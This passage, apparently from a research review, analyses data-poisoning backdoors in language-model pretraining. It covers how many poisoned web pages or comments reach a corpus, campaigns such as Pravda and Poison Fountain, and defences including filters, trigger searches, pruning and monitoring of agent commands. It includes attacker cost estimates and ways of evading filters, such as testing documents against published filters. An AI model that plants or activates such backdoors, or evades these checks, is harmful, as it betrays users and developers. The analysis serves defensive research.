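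Even the estimate in the first row is probably too low. The 3.4% includes all pages that show comments, whether or not they still accept new ones. In the paper's breakdown by platform, about 23% of comment pages let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would raise 190,000 to around 850,000. But that breakdown lists 372,883 comment pages, more than twice the number of pages in the main scan, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same sample. The simulation also assumes that no moderator deletes the comment and that the crawler returns after it appears.

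A larger problem is that the 250 documents and the 0.13% come from different kinds of poison. The inserted comments were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 250 documents, and would have to attempt insertions on about 6.5 million pages. Nobody has tested how many short comments it takes to plant the same backdoor.

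Writing better comments seems to help the attacker little. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly. Pages with their original comments also passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters apply to whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page.

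### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they didn't work as a way to get text into a corpus. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because a script fills them only when someone opens the page. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame that text extraction can't read. The little readable text came from the advertising platform or stray code, not from advertisers.

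Rewriting pages with a language model removes some kinds of poison more often than others. The researchers inserted four kinds into pages that had already passed the filters, then had a model paraphrase each page. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about 16 million attempts for gibberish and 290,000 for the company claims, instead of the 190,000 needed without rewriting.

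After rewriting, the harmful answer survived in 70% of the jailbreak poison documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Because a trigger is odd, it is unlikely to appear in clean text, but a model asked for polished prose is also likely to delete it. Rewriting may therefore push attackers towards fluent claims, which clean text on the same subject can contradict.

### Do larger corpora make the attack easier?

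By this formula, whether a larger corpus makes the attack easier, as Souly and colleagues claim, depends on how the corpus grows. If a developer keeps twice as many pages from the same crawl, $p$ roughly doubles and the attacker needs about half as many attempts. If the developer crawls twice as many sites with the same filters, the attacker has more pages to choose from, but each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Adding licensed books or model-written text doesn't help the attacker.

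Stricter filtering can reverse the trend. If poisoned pages survived filtering as often as average raw pages, an attacker would need about 75 times as many attempts to get the same number through DCLM's filters as through C4's. But their survival rate may be higher or lower. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible documents with deliberate errors. C4's filters kept 50.8% of it and FineWeb's kept 13.0%, both higher than for raw pages, while DCLM's kept 0.1%. Filters for source code kept 93.6% of the code from the service, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code files from GitHub.

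Developers can also exclude documents by source. The report on *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a model for European languages, describes removing domains under EU sanctions, including a large pro-Russian network called Pravda. Such a blocklist reduces $p$ to zero for the listed sites but doesn't affect comments posted on other sites.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of C4's most important and best-maintained sources blocked crawlers completely between 2023 and 2024, but Pravda's sites give crawlers a directory of their pages. If reputable sites block crawlers while propaganda sites remain open to them, the attacker's share of the available text rises without any extra effort. None of these studies tracks any single route into a corpus over several years, so it is unclear whether a document's chance of inclusion is rising or falling overall.

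### Propaganda in the archive

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of earlier attacks in two image datasets and found none. Since then, the largest suspected attempt to influence language models has come from the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

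If the Pravda articles passed FineWeb's filters at the same rate as raw pages, about 3,500 would reach a corpus. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern. But Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to plant one false claim, and the Pravda articles cover many stories that other sources dispute.

DFRLab couldn't test the effect directly, because the training data for the open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older articles to see whether the model would continue them word for word. The model reproduced most of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

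Archiving a page doesn't guarantee its use in training, and DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence of this. But the test can't show that Meta filtered the pages out. A model seldom memorises a page it has trained on only once, so the pages could still have been in the corpus. A model can also reproduce an article without stating its claims as fact in other answers.

Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's stories. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that they did so in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticise that report for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to very narrow questions. They attribute these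 results to a lack of reliable pages about those subjects. The chatbots can search the web while answering, so none of these percentages measures what the models learned in training.

### Campaigns to poison AI crawlers

Poison Fountain began around the start of 2026 as an open attempt to damage AI models. Website owners who join it send visiting crawlers to its faulty text and code. Futurism reports a claim that its members work for major US AI companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them.

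They then searched the Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents. The total was 564 when they included the output of two crawler traps, which generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. All came from sites run by the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked didn't appear in the archive. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so those crawlers may have collected more.

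The researchers also scanned over 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls. Those crawls had captured 36 pages from Nepenthes, one of the traps, and the scan found one of them. The researchers had expected about one, because their reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. This is a rare check of an estimated survival rate against a released corpus, though a single page can't confirm the rate precisely.

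Some campaigns have put false claims into AI answers, but apparently through live search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. In a case quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is too fast for pretraining, but a search tool can pick up a claim from a single page.

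Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained no models on the material they collected, so they couldn't measure its effect, but there is little reason to expect 14 documents to have one. Poison Fountain's errors vary from document to document and have no common trigger, so they don't create a backdoor as 250 matching documents can. The campaign most resembles the untargeted corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, where the damage grew with the share of bad tokens. To make models generally worse, it would have to corrupt a noticeable share of the corpus, which would be harder in a larger corpus.

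## What it takes to find a few hundred documents in a web-scale corpus

A developer can still catch poisoned documents after they have passed ordinary quality filters. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. But a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus, and most defences have only been tested on datasets where at least 1% of the examples were poisoned.

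### Why false alarms swamp the poison

Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would amount to 15 billion documents at an assumed average of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose 250 of these are poisoned, and a filter finds them all but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It then flags 15 million clean documents, and only one flagged document in 60,000 is poisoned. In general,

$$\text{poisoned share of flagged documents} = \frac{r\,k}{r\,k + a\,N}$$

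where $k$ is the number of poisoned documents, $N$ the number of clean ones, $r$ the filter's recall (the share of poisoned documents it flags) and $a$ its false-positive rate. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, even a filter with perfect recall could make only one mistake per 60 million clean documents.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for collections that a chatbot searches while answering. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real detections unless the false-positive rate is extremely low, so it recommends using its detector to screen documents initially, not to block them automatically.

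In pretraining, though, the developer doesn't have to check every flagged document. Deleting all 15 million would remove 0.1% of the corpus, and developers already discard far more than that for poor quality. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore tolerable for stopping an attack, even though it makes it very hard to find out whether one has occurred. The main drawback is that a filter for unusual text also deletes harmless unusual text, including rare facts that appear nowhere else.

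### Removing part of the poison can be enough

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. That is true if the attacker has supplied much more poison than the model needs, but not if the amount is close to the minimum. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, which was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size. Removing fewer might also work, since the minimum is between 100 and 250.

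An attacker who expects a filter with recall $r$ can compensate by getting $1/(1-r)$ times as many documents to the filter. The table shows how many must reach the filter for 250 to get through. The last column uses an estimate from Graf and colleagues' comment experiments that about 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus.

| Recall of the extra filter | Poisoned documents that must reach it | Web pages to try |
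|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 625 | 480,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 190 million |

Even a mediocre filter more than doubles the attacker's work, and one with 99% recall multiplies it by a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching each document. In practice, the documents in one attack resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Suppose it catches every document written in nine styles and misses every document in a tenth. Its average recall across the ten styles is 90%, but it catches nothing from an attacker who uses the tenth. The relevant figure is therefore the filter's recall on the style it catches least often. Developers who publish their filters make that style easier to find, because attackers can test documents against the filter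 before posting them.

### Machine time and human time

Running a language model with $M$ parameters over a token takes about $2M$ arithmetic operations. Training a model with $P$ parameters takes about $6P$ operations per token, because the backward pass that computes the parameter changes costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Scanning the whole corpus once therefore costs

$$\frac{2M}{6P} = \frac{M}{3P}$$

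of the training budget. The size of the corpus cancels out. If the scanner stays the same size while the trained model grows, scanning takes up a smaller and smaller share of the budget.

The burden of human review doesn't fall in this way. The assumptions behind the next table are Chinchilla-optimal corpora, 1,000 tokens per document, a 1-billion-parameter scanner with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and reviewers who spend one minute on each flagged document and work 2,000 hours a year.

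| Model being trained | Scanning cost, share of training compute | Flagged documents | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 2.6% | 260,000 | about 2 person-years |
| 70 billion | 0.5% | 1.4 million | about 12 person-years |
| 1 trillion | 0.03% | 20 million | about 170 person-years |

If the number of reviewers stays fixed, the false-positive rate has to fall in proportion to the size of the corpus.

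A stronger model could do most of the reading. In the Llama 3 example, running a 70-billion-parameter model over the 15 million flagged documents would take about 0.03% of the training compute, because they make up 0.1% of the corpus. If that model also wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents, and its mistakes were unrelated to the scanner's, 15,000 documents would remain, or about 250 hours of reading. The true number would be higher, because both models would probably wrongly flag many of the same strange but harmless pages.

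These figures cover only documents that have passed the developer's other filters. If those filters keep a tenth of the pages, scanning all the pages before filtering would take ten times as much compute.

### Odd text and repeated text

The gibberish poison behind the 250-document result may be among the easiest to filter out. Each document contains hundreds of random tokens, so its perplexity is very high. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't show how many of these documents would pass a perplexity filter.

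Fluent poison is harder to catch. *SCOUT* (2025) examined attacks that use ordinary medical vocabulary as triggers in medical text classifiers. It reports that defences based on linguistic irregularities fail against such triggers, and instead measures which words consistently push the classifier towards one answer. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison is also ordinary technical prose, with no imitation chat format that a filter could look for. When the trigger is a company's name in a file path, a filter has no rare string to look for either.

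Removing near-duplicates probably wouldn't help much against the gibberish attack either. Each poisoned document starts with a different passage of ordinary text and ends with different random tokens, so the documents share little except the trigger. A more targeted search would look for rare strings that recur in a few hundred otherwise unrelated documents and are always followed by the same kind of text. An attack with a fixed trigger can't easily avoid this pattern, and adding more documents to get past other filters makes it more visible. But product codes, usernames and standard legal notices leave similar patterns, so the search could also produce many false alarms.

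*Winter Soldier* showed that indirect poisoning can teach a model to respond to a prompt that never appears in its training data, so a data filter that searches for that prompt would not find the poisoned documents.

### Separating poisoned and clean examples by how a model learns them

Other defences use the training process to find the poison. Image classifiers often learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because the trigger is an easy shortcut to the attacker's label.

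Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, exploit this with a method called HARVEY, which trains a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. They first train an ordinary network and select the half of the data with the lowest prediction error, which contains most of the poison. They then train a new network on that half while making it unlearn the rest, and use its errors to select a smaller, more heavily poisoned set. After several rounds, they discard the examples that the network predicts with low error, recover some clean images discarded by mistake, and train the final model on what remains.

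HARVEY usually found more than 99% of the poison when 10% of the images were poisoned. In one test on CIFAR10, it caught every poisoned image, but only 70% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag more than 700 million clean documents in a web corpus of 15 billion.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, record how uncertain the network is about each example throughout training and keep the examples with the highest average uncertainty. Between measurements, they make the network partly unlearn uncertain examples to widen the gap in uncertainty between these and the poison. On CIFAR10, this keeps about 55% of the images, yet the final model is about as accurate as one trained on all of them.

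The new method also withstands attacks that defeat HARVEY. One such attack is designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones. When 5% of CIFAR10 was poisoned, its success rate was 75% with HARVEY and 6% with the new method. The new method took 0.75 to 1.25 times as long as ordinary training, while the slowest rival took up to nearly 39 times as long.

However, the lowest poison fraction in these tests was 1%, about 600,000 times the fraction that 250 documents make up in a corpus of 15 billion. Even at 1%, the network learned the backdoor more slowly and the gap between poisoned and clean examples narrowed. The only language tests used BERT, a small text model, to classify film reviews. In one, the attack still succeeded 12.7% of the time after filtering.

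Two features of pretraining also make these methods hard to transfer:

- **The number of passes.** The image experiments used 50 passes through the data to select clean examples, and then up to 200 more to train the final model. Language models usually see most of their pretraining data once. Training a 1-billion-parameter detector for 50 passes would cost about 70% as much as training a 70-billion-parameter model for one.
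- **The payload.** A model can learn that gibberish follows a trigger, but it can't learn to predict the random tokens themselves. Those tokens remain highly uncertain, so a rule that keeps the most uncertain examples might keep exactly the documents it should remove.

### Trusted sources and tracing influence

A developer can also reduce the amount of poison without detecting any of it. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. If a developer samples a tenth of the anonymous text, only about a tenth of the poisoned documents in it reach the model, the same reduction a filter with 90% recall would achieve. But this also discards nine-tenths of the clean anonymous text, and there isn't enough trusted text to replace it. Wikipedia, for example, is a tiny part of the corpus that Graf and colleagues examined.

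If a model misbehaves, a developer might try to trace the behaviour to particular training examples using influence methods, which estimate how much each example contributed to a given output. A direct version computes a gradient, the parameter change that an example would cause, for every document in the corpus. That takes about as much computation as training on the corpus again, and the developer needs an example of the bad behaviour to start.

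There is little evidence on how well this works when poison is very rare. The closest evidence is in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, which tests a method that looks for words that strongly influence a chatbot's answer and recur across the documents it retrieved. The method is less sensitive when an attacker has planted few documents. It also searches only the handful of documents retrieved for a question, which is far easier than searching a pretraining corpus.

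The hard part of finding poisoned documents is learning what the trigger is. Once a developer knows a rare trigger, an ordinary text search of the corpus will return the documents that contain it, with few false alarms.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

The developer can look for the trigger in the trained model instead of the data. This avoids the base-rate problem in the corpus, because there is only one model to examine, however many documents it was trained on. But there are enormously many possible triggers, and, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains, a tester would have to guess the phrase because nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour reveals it.

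In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well such searches work on about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. The researchers assumed the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

Their simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on roughly 150 prompts. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the candidates, so this shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a defender could test every token individually, but not all $10^{15}$ three-token sequences.

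Gradient-based searches for a trigger avoid trying every sequence, but they never found the planted trigger, only other strings that made the model misbehave. Such strings also complicate the simpler search. In one Qwen model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens caused the same error as the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how strongly the input affects the parameters behind the behaviour, because planted triggers reduced that effect more than other strings did. They also suggest that a model that so many strings can mislead is itself suspicious, even if nobody finds the trigger.

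Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner samples text from the model in the hope that memorised poison will appear, then looks for strings that recur and have an unusual effect on the output, so it doesn't need a list of candidates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

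Other backdoors appear less often in sampled text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled texts was related to it. Pretraining poison could be much harder to find this way. If a model produced text in the same proportions as its training data, 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion would appear about once in 60 million samples. The scanner could do better by prompting the model with text that tends to precede the trigger, but in the gibberish attack the trigger follows arbitrary passages.

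The search is easier if the defender doesn't need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor with a trigger based on Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly didn't respond to lookalike phrases, which would make them harder to find by approximate guesses.

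### Looking inside the model and removing the backdoor

A defender can also examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch the output to French or German in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It decomposed the models' activity into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Disabling certain features suppressed the backdoor, but the features that best detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. The researchers already knew the triggers, so the study is better evidence of how backdoors work than of how to find unknown ones.

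*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a detection method that needs less prior knowledge. Simple classifiers applied to a backdoored model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave, even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. They could flag misbehavior while a model is in use, but they were tested on models with deliberately planted backdoors, and a few hundred documents in pretraining might leave a weaker signal.

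Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of a language model's attention heads or half of its MLP layers, and tested backdoors that stop a model from refusing. The backdoors' success rate fell from about 21% to 10% when heads were deleted and to 7% when layers were deleted, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Few developers would accept that loss to remove a backdoor that may not exist. The same treatment failed on backdoors that make answers negative. With 90% of the components removed, those backdoors fired more often than before, while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

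### Can an attacker plant a trigger rule that nobody else can work out?

If a backdoor's trigger is a single known phrase, a defender can stop the attack by blocking that phrase. But a backdoor can also respond to any input that fits a rule, such as being written in a certain style, and the attacker can then replace each blocked input with a new one. The defender therefore has to recover the rule. In the worst case, the rule would work like a digital signature, and nobody but the attacker could work out how to produce a valid trigger.

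*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that ordinary data poisoning can't create such a rule. Suppose an attacker plants a rule using a set of examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The trained model shows the payload only when an input satisfies the rule, so anyone can classify inputs by checking whether the payload appears. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it equally well. This means an attacker can't use ordinary poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

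The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker doesn't edit the weights, control the randomness of training or optimise the inputs using a secret key.
- The defender can inspect the weights and everything the model receives as input.
- The defender has labelled examples that are representative of the attacker's triggers.

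Kaneko tested the result on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers with a large number at a secret position. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reached 85–93%. In another, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a problem related to those used in cryptography. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but neither side did better than chance on new ones.

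The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. A developer who suspects nothing has no triggered examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. Such examples might come from an investigation after an attack, or from a trigger search like those above. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if several phrases appeared together. An automated search found good enough examples to reconstruct rules with one or two phrases without extra resources, but 10,000 examples were mostly not enough to recover rules with ten phrases.

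For pretraining, the equal number of examples also helps the defender less than it seems to, because the count includes non-triggers and running the attacker's procedure could mean repeating the whole pretraining run. A defender would need a way to learn the rule with less compute, which should be easy for a fixed phrase because it appears in every triggered input. The proof shows that computational difficulty alone can't keep a poisoned rule secret once the defender has enough representative examples, but it doesn't provide a way to detect or remove a backdoor.

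### Checking actions before they run

Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean training data. Whatever the trigger, their backdoor works only if the agent runs a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. A separate classifier can also screen each command before it runs.

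These checks work regardless of the number of poisoned documents or the size of the corpus. They also work when the trigger is an ordinary file path, which a developer couldn't delete from users' requests without breaking legitimate tasks. But checking the downloaded script once isn't enough, because the attacker can change it later without touching the model. It is safer to restrict all downloading and running of outside code.

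False alarms still matter, because users who must approve too many harmless commands may stop reading them. Monitoring actions helps much less when the payload is text, such as a biased recommendation or a small security flaw in otherwise useful code, because there may be no obviously dangerous command to block.

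## Extrapolating to larger models and corpora than those tested

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Developers now train large models on more than fifty times as much text, so any estimate of how many poisoned documents such a model needs is an extrapolation. For the gibberish backdoor, the published results support a rough upper limit of several hundred to a few thousand documents, depending mainly on how much text the model trains on relative to its size.

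### The gap between the tests and current training runs

Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish the size of their models or corpora, so open models provide the best comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest controlled poisoning test | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | about 18 trillion | 248 |
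| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Apertus, smaller version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

*Apertus* estimates that pretraining its larger model took $6.74 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 330 times the computation for the 13-billion-parameter test model.

Apertus also comes closest to a poisoning test at this scale, because its developers planted harmless poison in the corpus. They added 50 conversations, each included twice, with a trigger meant to make the model switch to German, and false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents per fact. If the trigger works, about 100 exposures are enough even among 15 trillion tokens. If it fails, the result will be weak evidence about the effect of corpus size, since 100 exposures may be too few in any corpus.

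Apertus's training objective, Goldfish loss, complicates the comparison because it skips about 2% of tokens to stop the model from memorizing passages word for word. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones it skips, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. A backdoor might survive this because different poisoned documents have different gaps but teach the same rule.

### An upper limit for the gibberish backdoor

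In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded in every corpus from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The threshold grew fastest if it was just above 100 in the smallest corpus and 250 in the largest. If it follows a power law, the exponent is then at most

$$\frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/6)} \approx \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 43} \approx 0.24$$

For a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, twice the size of the Apertus corpus, this gives

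$$k^{*} \le 250 \times \left(\frac{30{,}000}{260}\right)^{0.24} \approx 800$$

The table compares this limit with other kinds of growth, all starting from 250 documents at 260 billion tokens.

| How the threshold grows with the corpus | Documents needed at 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 250 |
| Like log log, as in the Llama fine-tuning formula | about 263 |
| Steepest power law that fits | about 800 |
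| In proportion to the corpus (ruled out by the experiments) | about 29,000 |

The difference between 250 and 800 poisoned documents matters little to an attacker. At the average length of the original poisoned documents, 800 contain about 1.3 million tokens. If 0.13% of attempts reach the corpus, as in Graf and colleagues' comment experiments, the attacker has to try about 615,000 web pages instead of 190,000.

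The tests covered a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, and the limit holds only if the same power law continues for another 115-fold. Poisoning trends can reverse outside the tested range. In *Homeopathic Learning*, models fine-tuned on 30,000 number lists answered in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. The rate was zero when all or none of the lists were poisoned. Someone who had tested only shares above 30% would have concluded that reducing the share of poisoned lists always makes the poisoning more effective.

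The limit also covers only one backdoor, measured before post-training. It doesn't apply to the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, whose rare-string version, with 2,500 documents, worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

### Models with far more than 20 tokens per parameter

The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion. At the larger model's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 30-trillion-token corpus would correspond to a model with about 1.5 trillion parameters. A smaller model trained on the same corpus could be harder to poison, because the increase in model size may have offset some of the dilution of the poisoned data in the tests.

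The formula from the discussion of pretraining, $k^{*} = c\,D^{\beta}/P^{\gamma}$, also gives an upper limit on the threshold for such models. Souly and colleagues tested eight pairings of model and corpus, and the threshold must lie between 100 and 250 in each. Many values of β and γ meet this condition. The table shows the highest threshold that any of them allows, assuming that larger models never need more poison than smaller ones.

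| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Highest threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 20 | about 800 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | about 1,100 |
| 70 billion | 30 trillion | 429 | about 1,600 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | about 3,200 |

These extrapolations show how much less certain the estimate becomes when a developer trains a small model on a huge corpus. They are not forecasts, because a constant threshold of 250 poisoned documents fits the same eight results.

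Other evidence suggests that such models do need more poison, since Wei and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues both found that more clean text weakens a model's memorisation. Gu and colleagues measured the minimum frequency at which invented biographies must appear in training data for a model to learn them. Extrapolating from their result to 15 trillion training tokens, a biography would have to appear roughly 1,100 to 1,500 times for an 8-billion-parameter model to learn it, but only about 100 to 130 times for a 70-billion-parameter model. If backdoors behave like biographies, 250 poisoned documents would be too few for the smaller model, but limited capacity would not stop the larger one from learning the backdoor.

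The backdoors in *Gaperon* don't narrow the range, because their 25,600 poisoned samples are far above any limit in the table.

Halder and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to carry an exponent from one ratio of data to parameters to another. In their solvable model of untargeted corruption, the exponent linking the poison fraction to the damage depends on which quantity becomes small first, the poison fraction or the ratio of dimensions (a stand-in for parameters) to training samples:

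$$\frac{q}{q+2} \;\text{ if the ratio stays fixed} \qquad\qquad 2-\frac{2}{q} \;\text{ if data becomes plentiful first}$$

$q$ describes how rare extreme values are in the data. If $q$ is 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Reducing the poison fraction tenfold then reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and about 32 in the second, so dilution protects the model much better when data is plentiful. The theory doesn't cover backdoors. The most helpful experiment for those would be to train one small model at 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter with the same few hundred poisoned documents.

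### Mixture-of-experts models

Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number used for each token.

It is unclear whether total or active parameter count matters for poisoning. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, trained on 30 trillion tokens has 30 tokens per total parameter and 1,000 per active parameter. The calculation above gives a highest threshold of about 800 documents if the total count matters and about 2,100 if the active count does.

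Routing could also change how quickly a backdoor fades. If the router sends the trigger to experts that process little other text, clean training would interfere less with what those experts have learned, so the backdoor would last longer than if the trigger went to heavily used experts.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) shows that attackers can backdoor mixture-of-experts language models. Its attack optimises the trigger and ties the planted behaviour to particular routing paths, with high success rates and little loss of ordinary performance. Someone who can only publish web pages can't control the trigger's route through the model in this way, so we can't tell from this result whether the architecture raises or lowers the number of documents an ordinary pretraining attack would need.

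### Rewritten and model-generated text

Synthetic text enters a corpus in two ways, and the evidence suggests that both make the attacker's task harder.

In the first, a language model rewrites web pages. Graf and colleagues measured a 1.2% survival rate for gibberish. At that rate, about 67,000 documents would have to reach this stage for 800 to get through, though fluent claims survive far more often.

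In the second, a model writes new text from prompts. If that model has a backdoor, its text could in principle poison the next model trained on it. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found poisoned content in less than 0.1% of the generated data. Poisoning as much as 40% of the first model's training data didn't raise the rate, because the attacker doesn't choose the prompts and ordinary prompts rarely elicit poisoned content. This low rate applies only to ordinary poison, since the paper also presents an attack designed to spread through synthetic data.

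Even a small share of poisoned documents can be a large number of them. If a developer generated a billion documents and one in a million contained the poison, the next training corpus would have 1,000 poisoned documents. A measured rate of "below 0.1%" doesn't rule this out.

### Late training phases and long reinforcement learning

Souly and colleagues spread the poison throughout pretraining, but many developers change the data mixture towards the end. The larger Apertus model entered its last data stage after 13.4 trillion tokens. The remaining 1.6 trillion tokens were about 22 per parameter, slightly more than the entire corpus of a Chinchilla-optimal model of its size. If that last stage contained no poisoned pages, the backdoor would have to survive all of it.

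Nobody has measured how such a phase affects a backdoor planted by a few hundred documents, and Hu and colleagues list this as an open question. The experiments on training order suggest that the phase would help the defender if the developer drops the poisoned source beforehand, but would help the attacker if the developer repeats that source during the phase.

The effect of long reinforcement learning is harder to assess because Hu and colleagues used only 200 tasks, whereas commercial developers may train agents for much longer. In the study's 4-billion-parameter agents, the rare-string backdoor succeeded on 13.8% of prompts before reinforcement learning and 10.5% after. Results varied so much between training runs that this drop could be noise.

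More training of the same kind might change little if the trigger never appears in it. But the longer an agent trains on realistic tasks, the more likely it is to encounter a trigger such as a company's name in a file path, run the wrong command and fail the task. Long reinforcement learning could therefore weaken the backdoors that worked best in the agent experiments while leaving rare-string backdoors mostly intact. No experiment has tested this at the length of a commercial training run.

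### Do researchers expect larger models to be more vulnerable?

Souly and colleagues think that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible to poisoning. They base this on their own result and Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from the same poisoned examples. But in the pretraining runs, the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant rather than falling. If that continues, attacks will become easier only if it becomes easier to get poisoned documents into the corpus.

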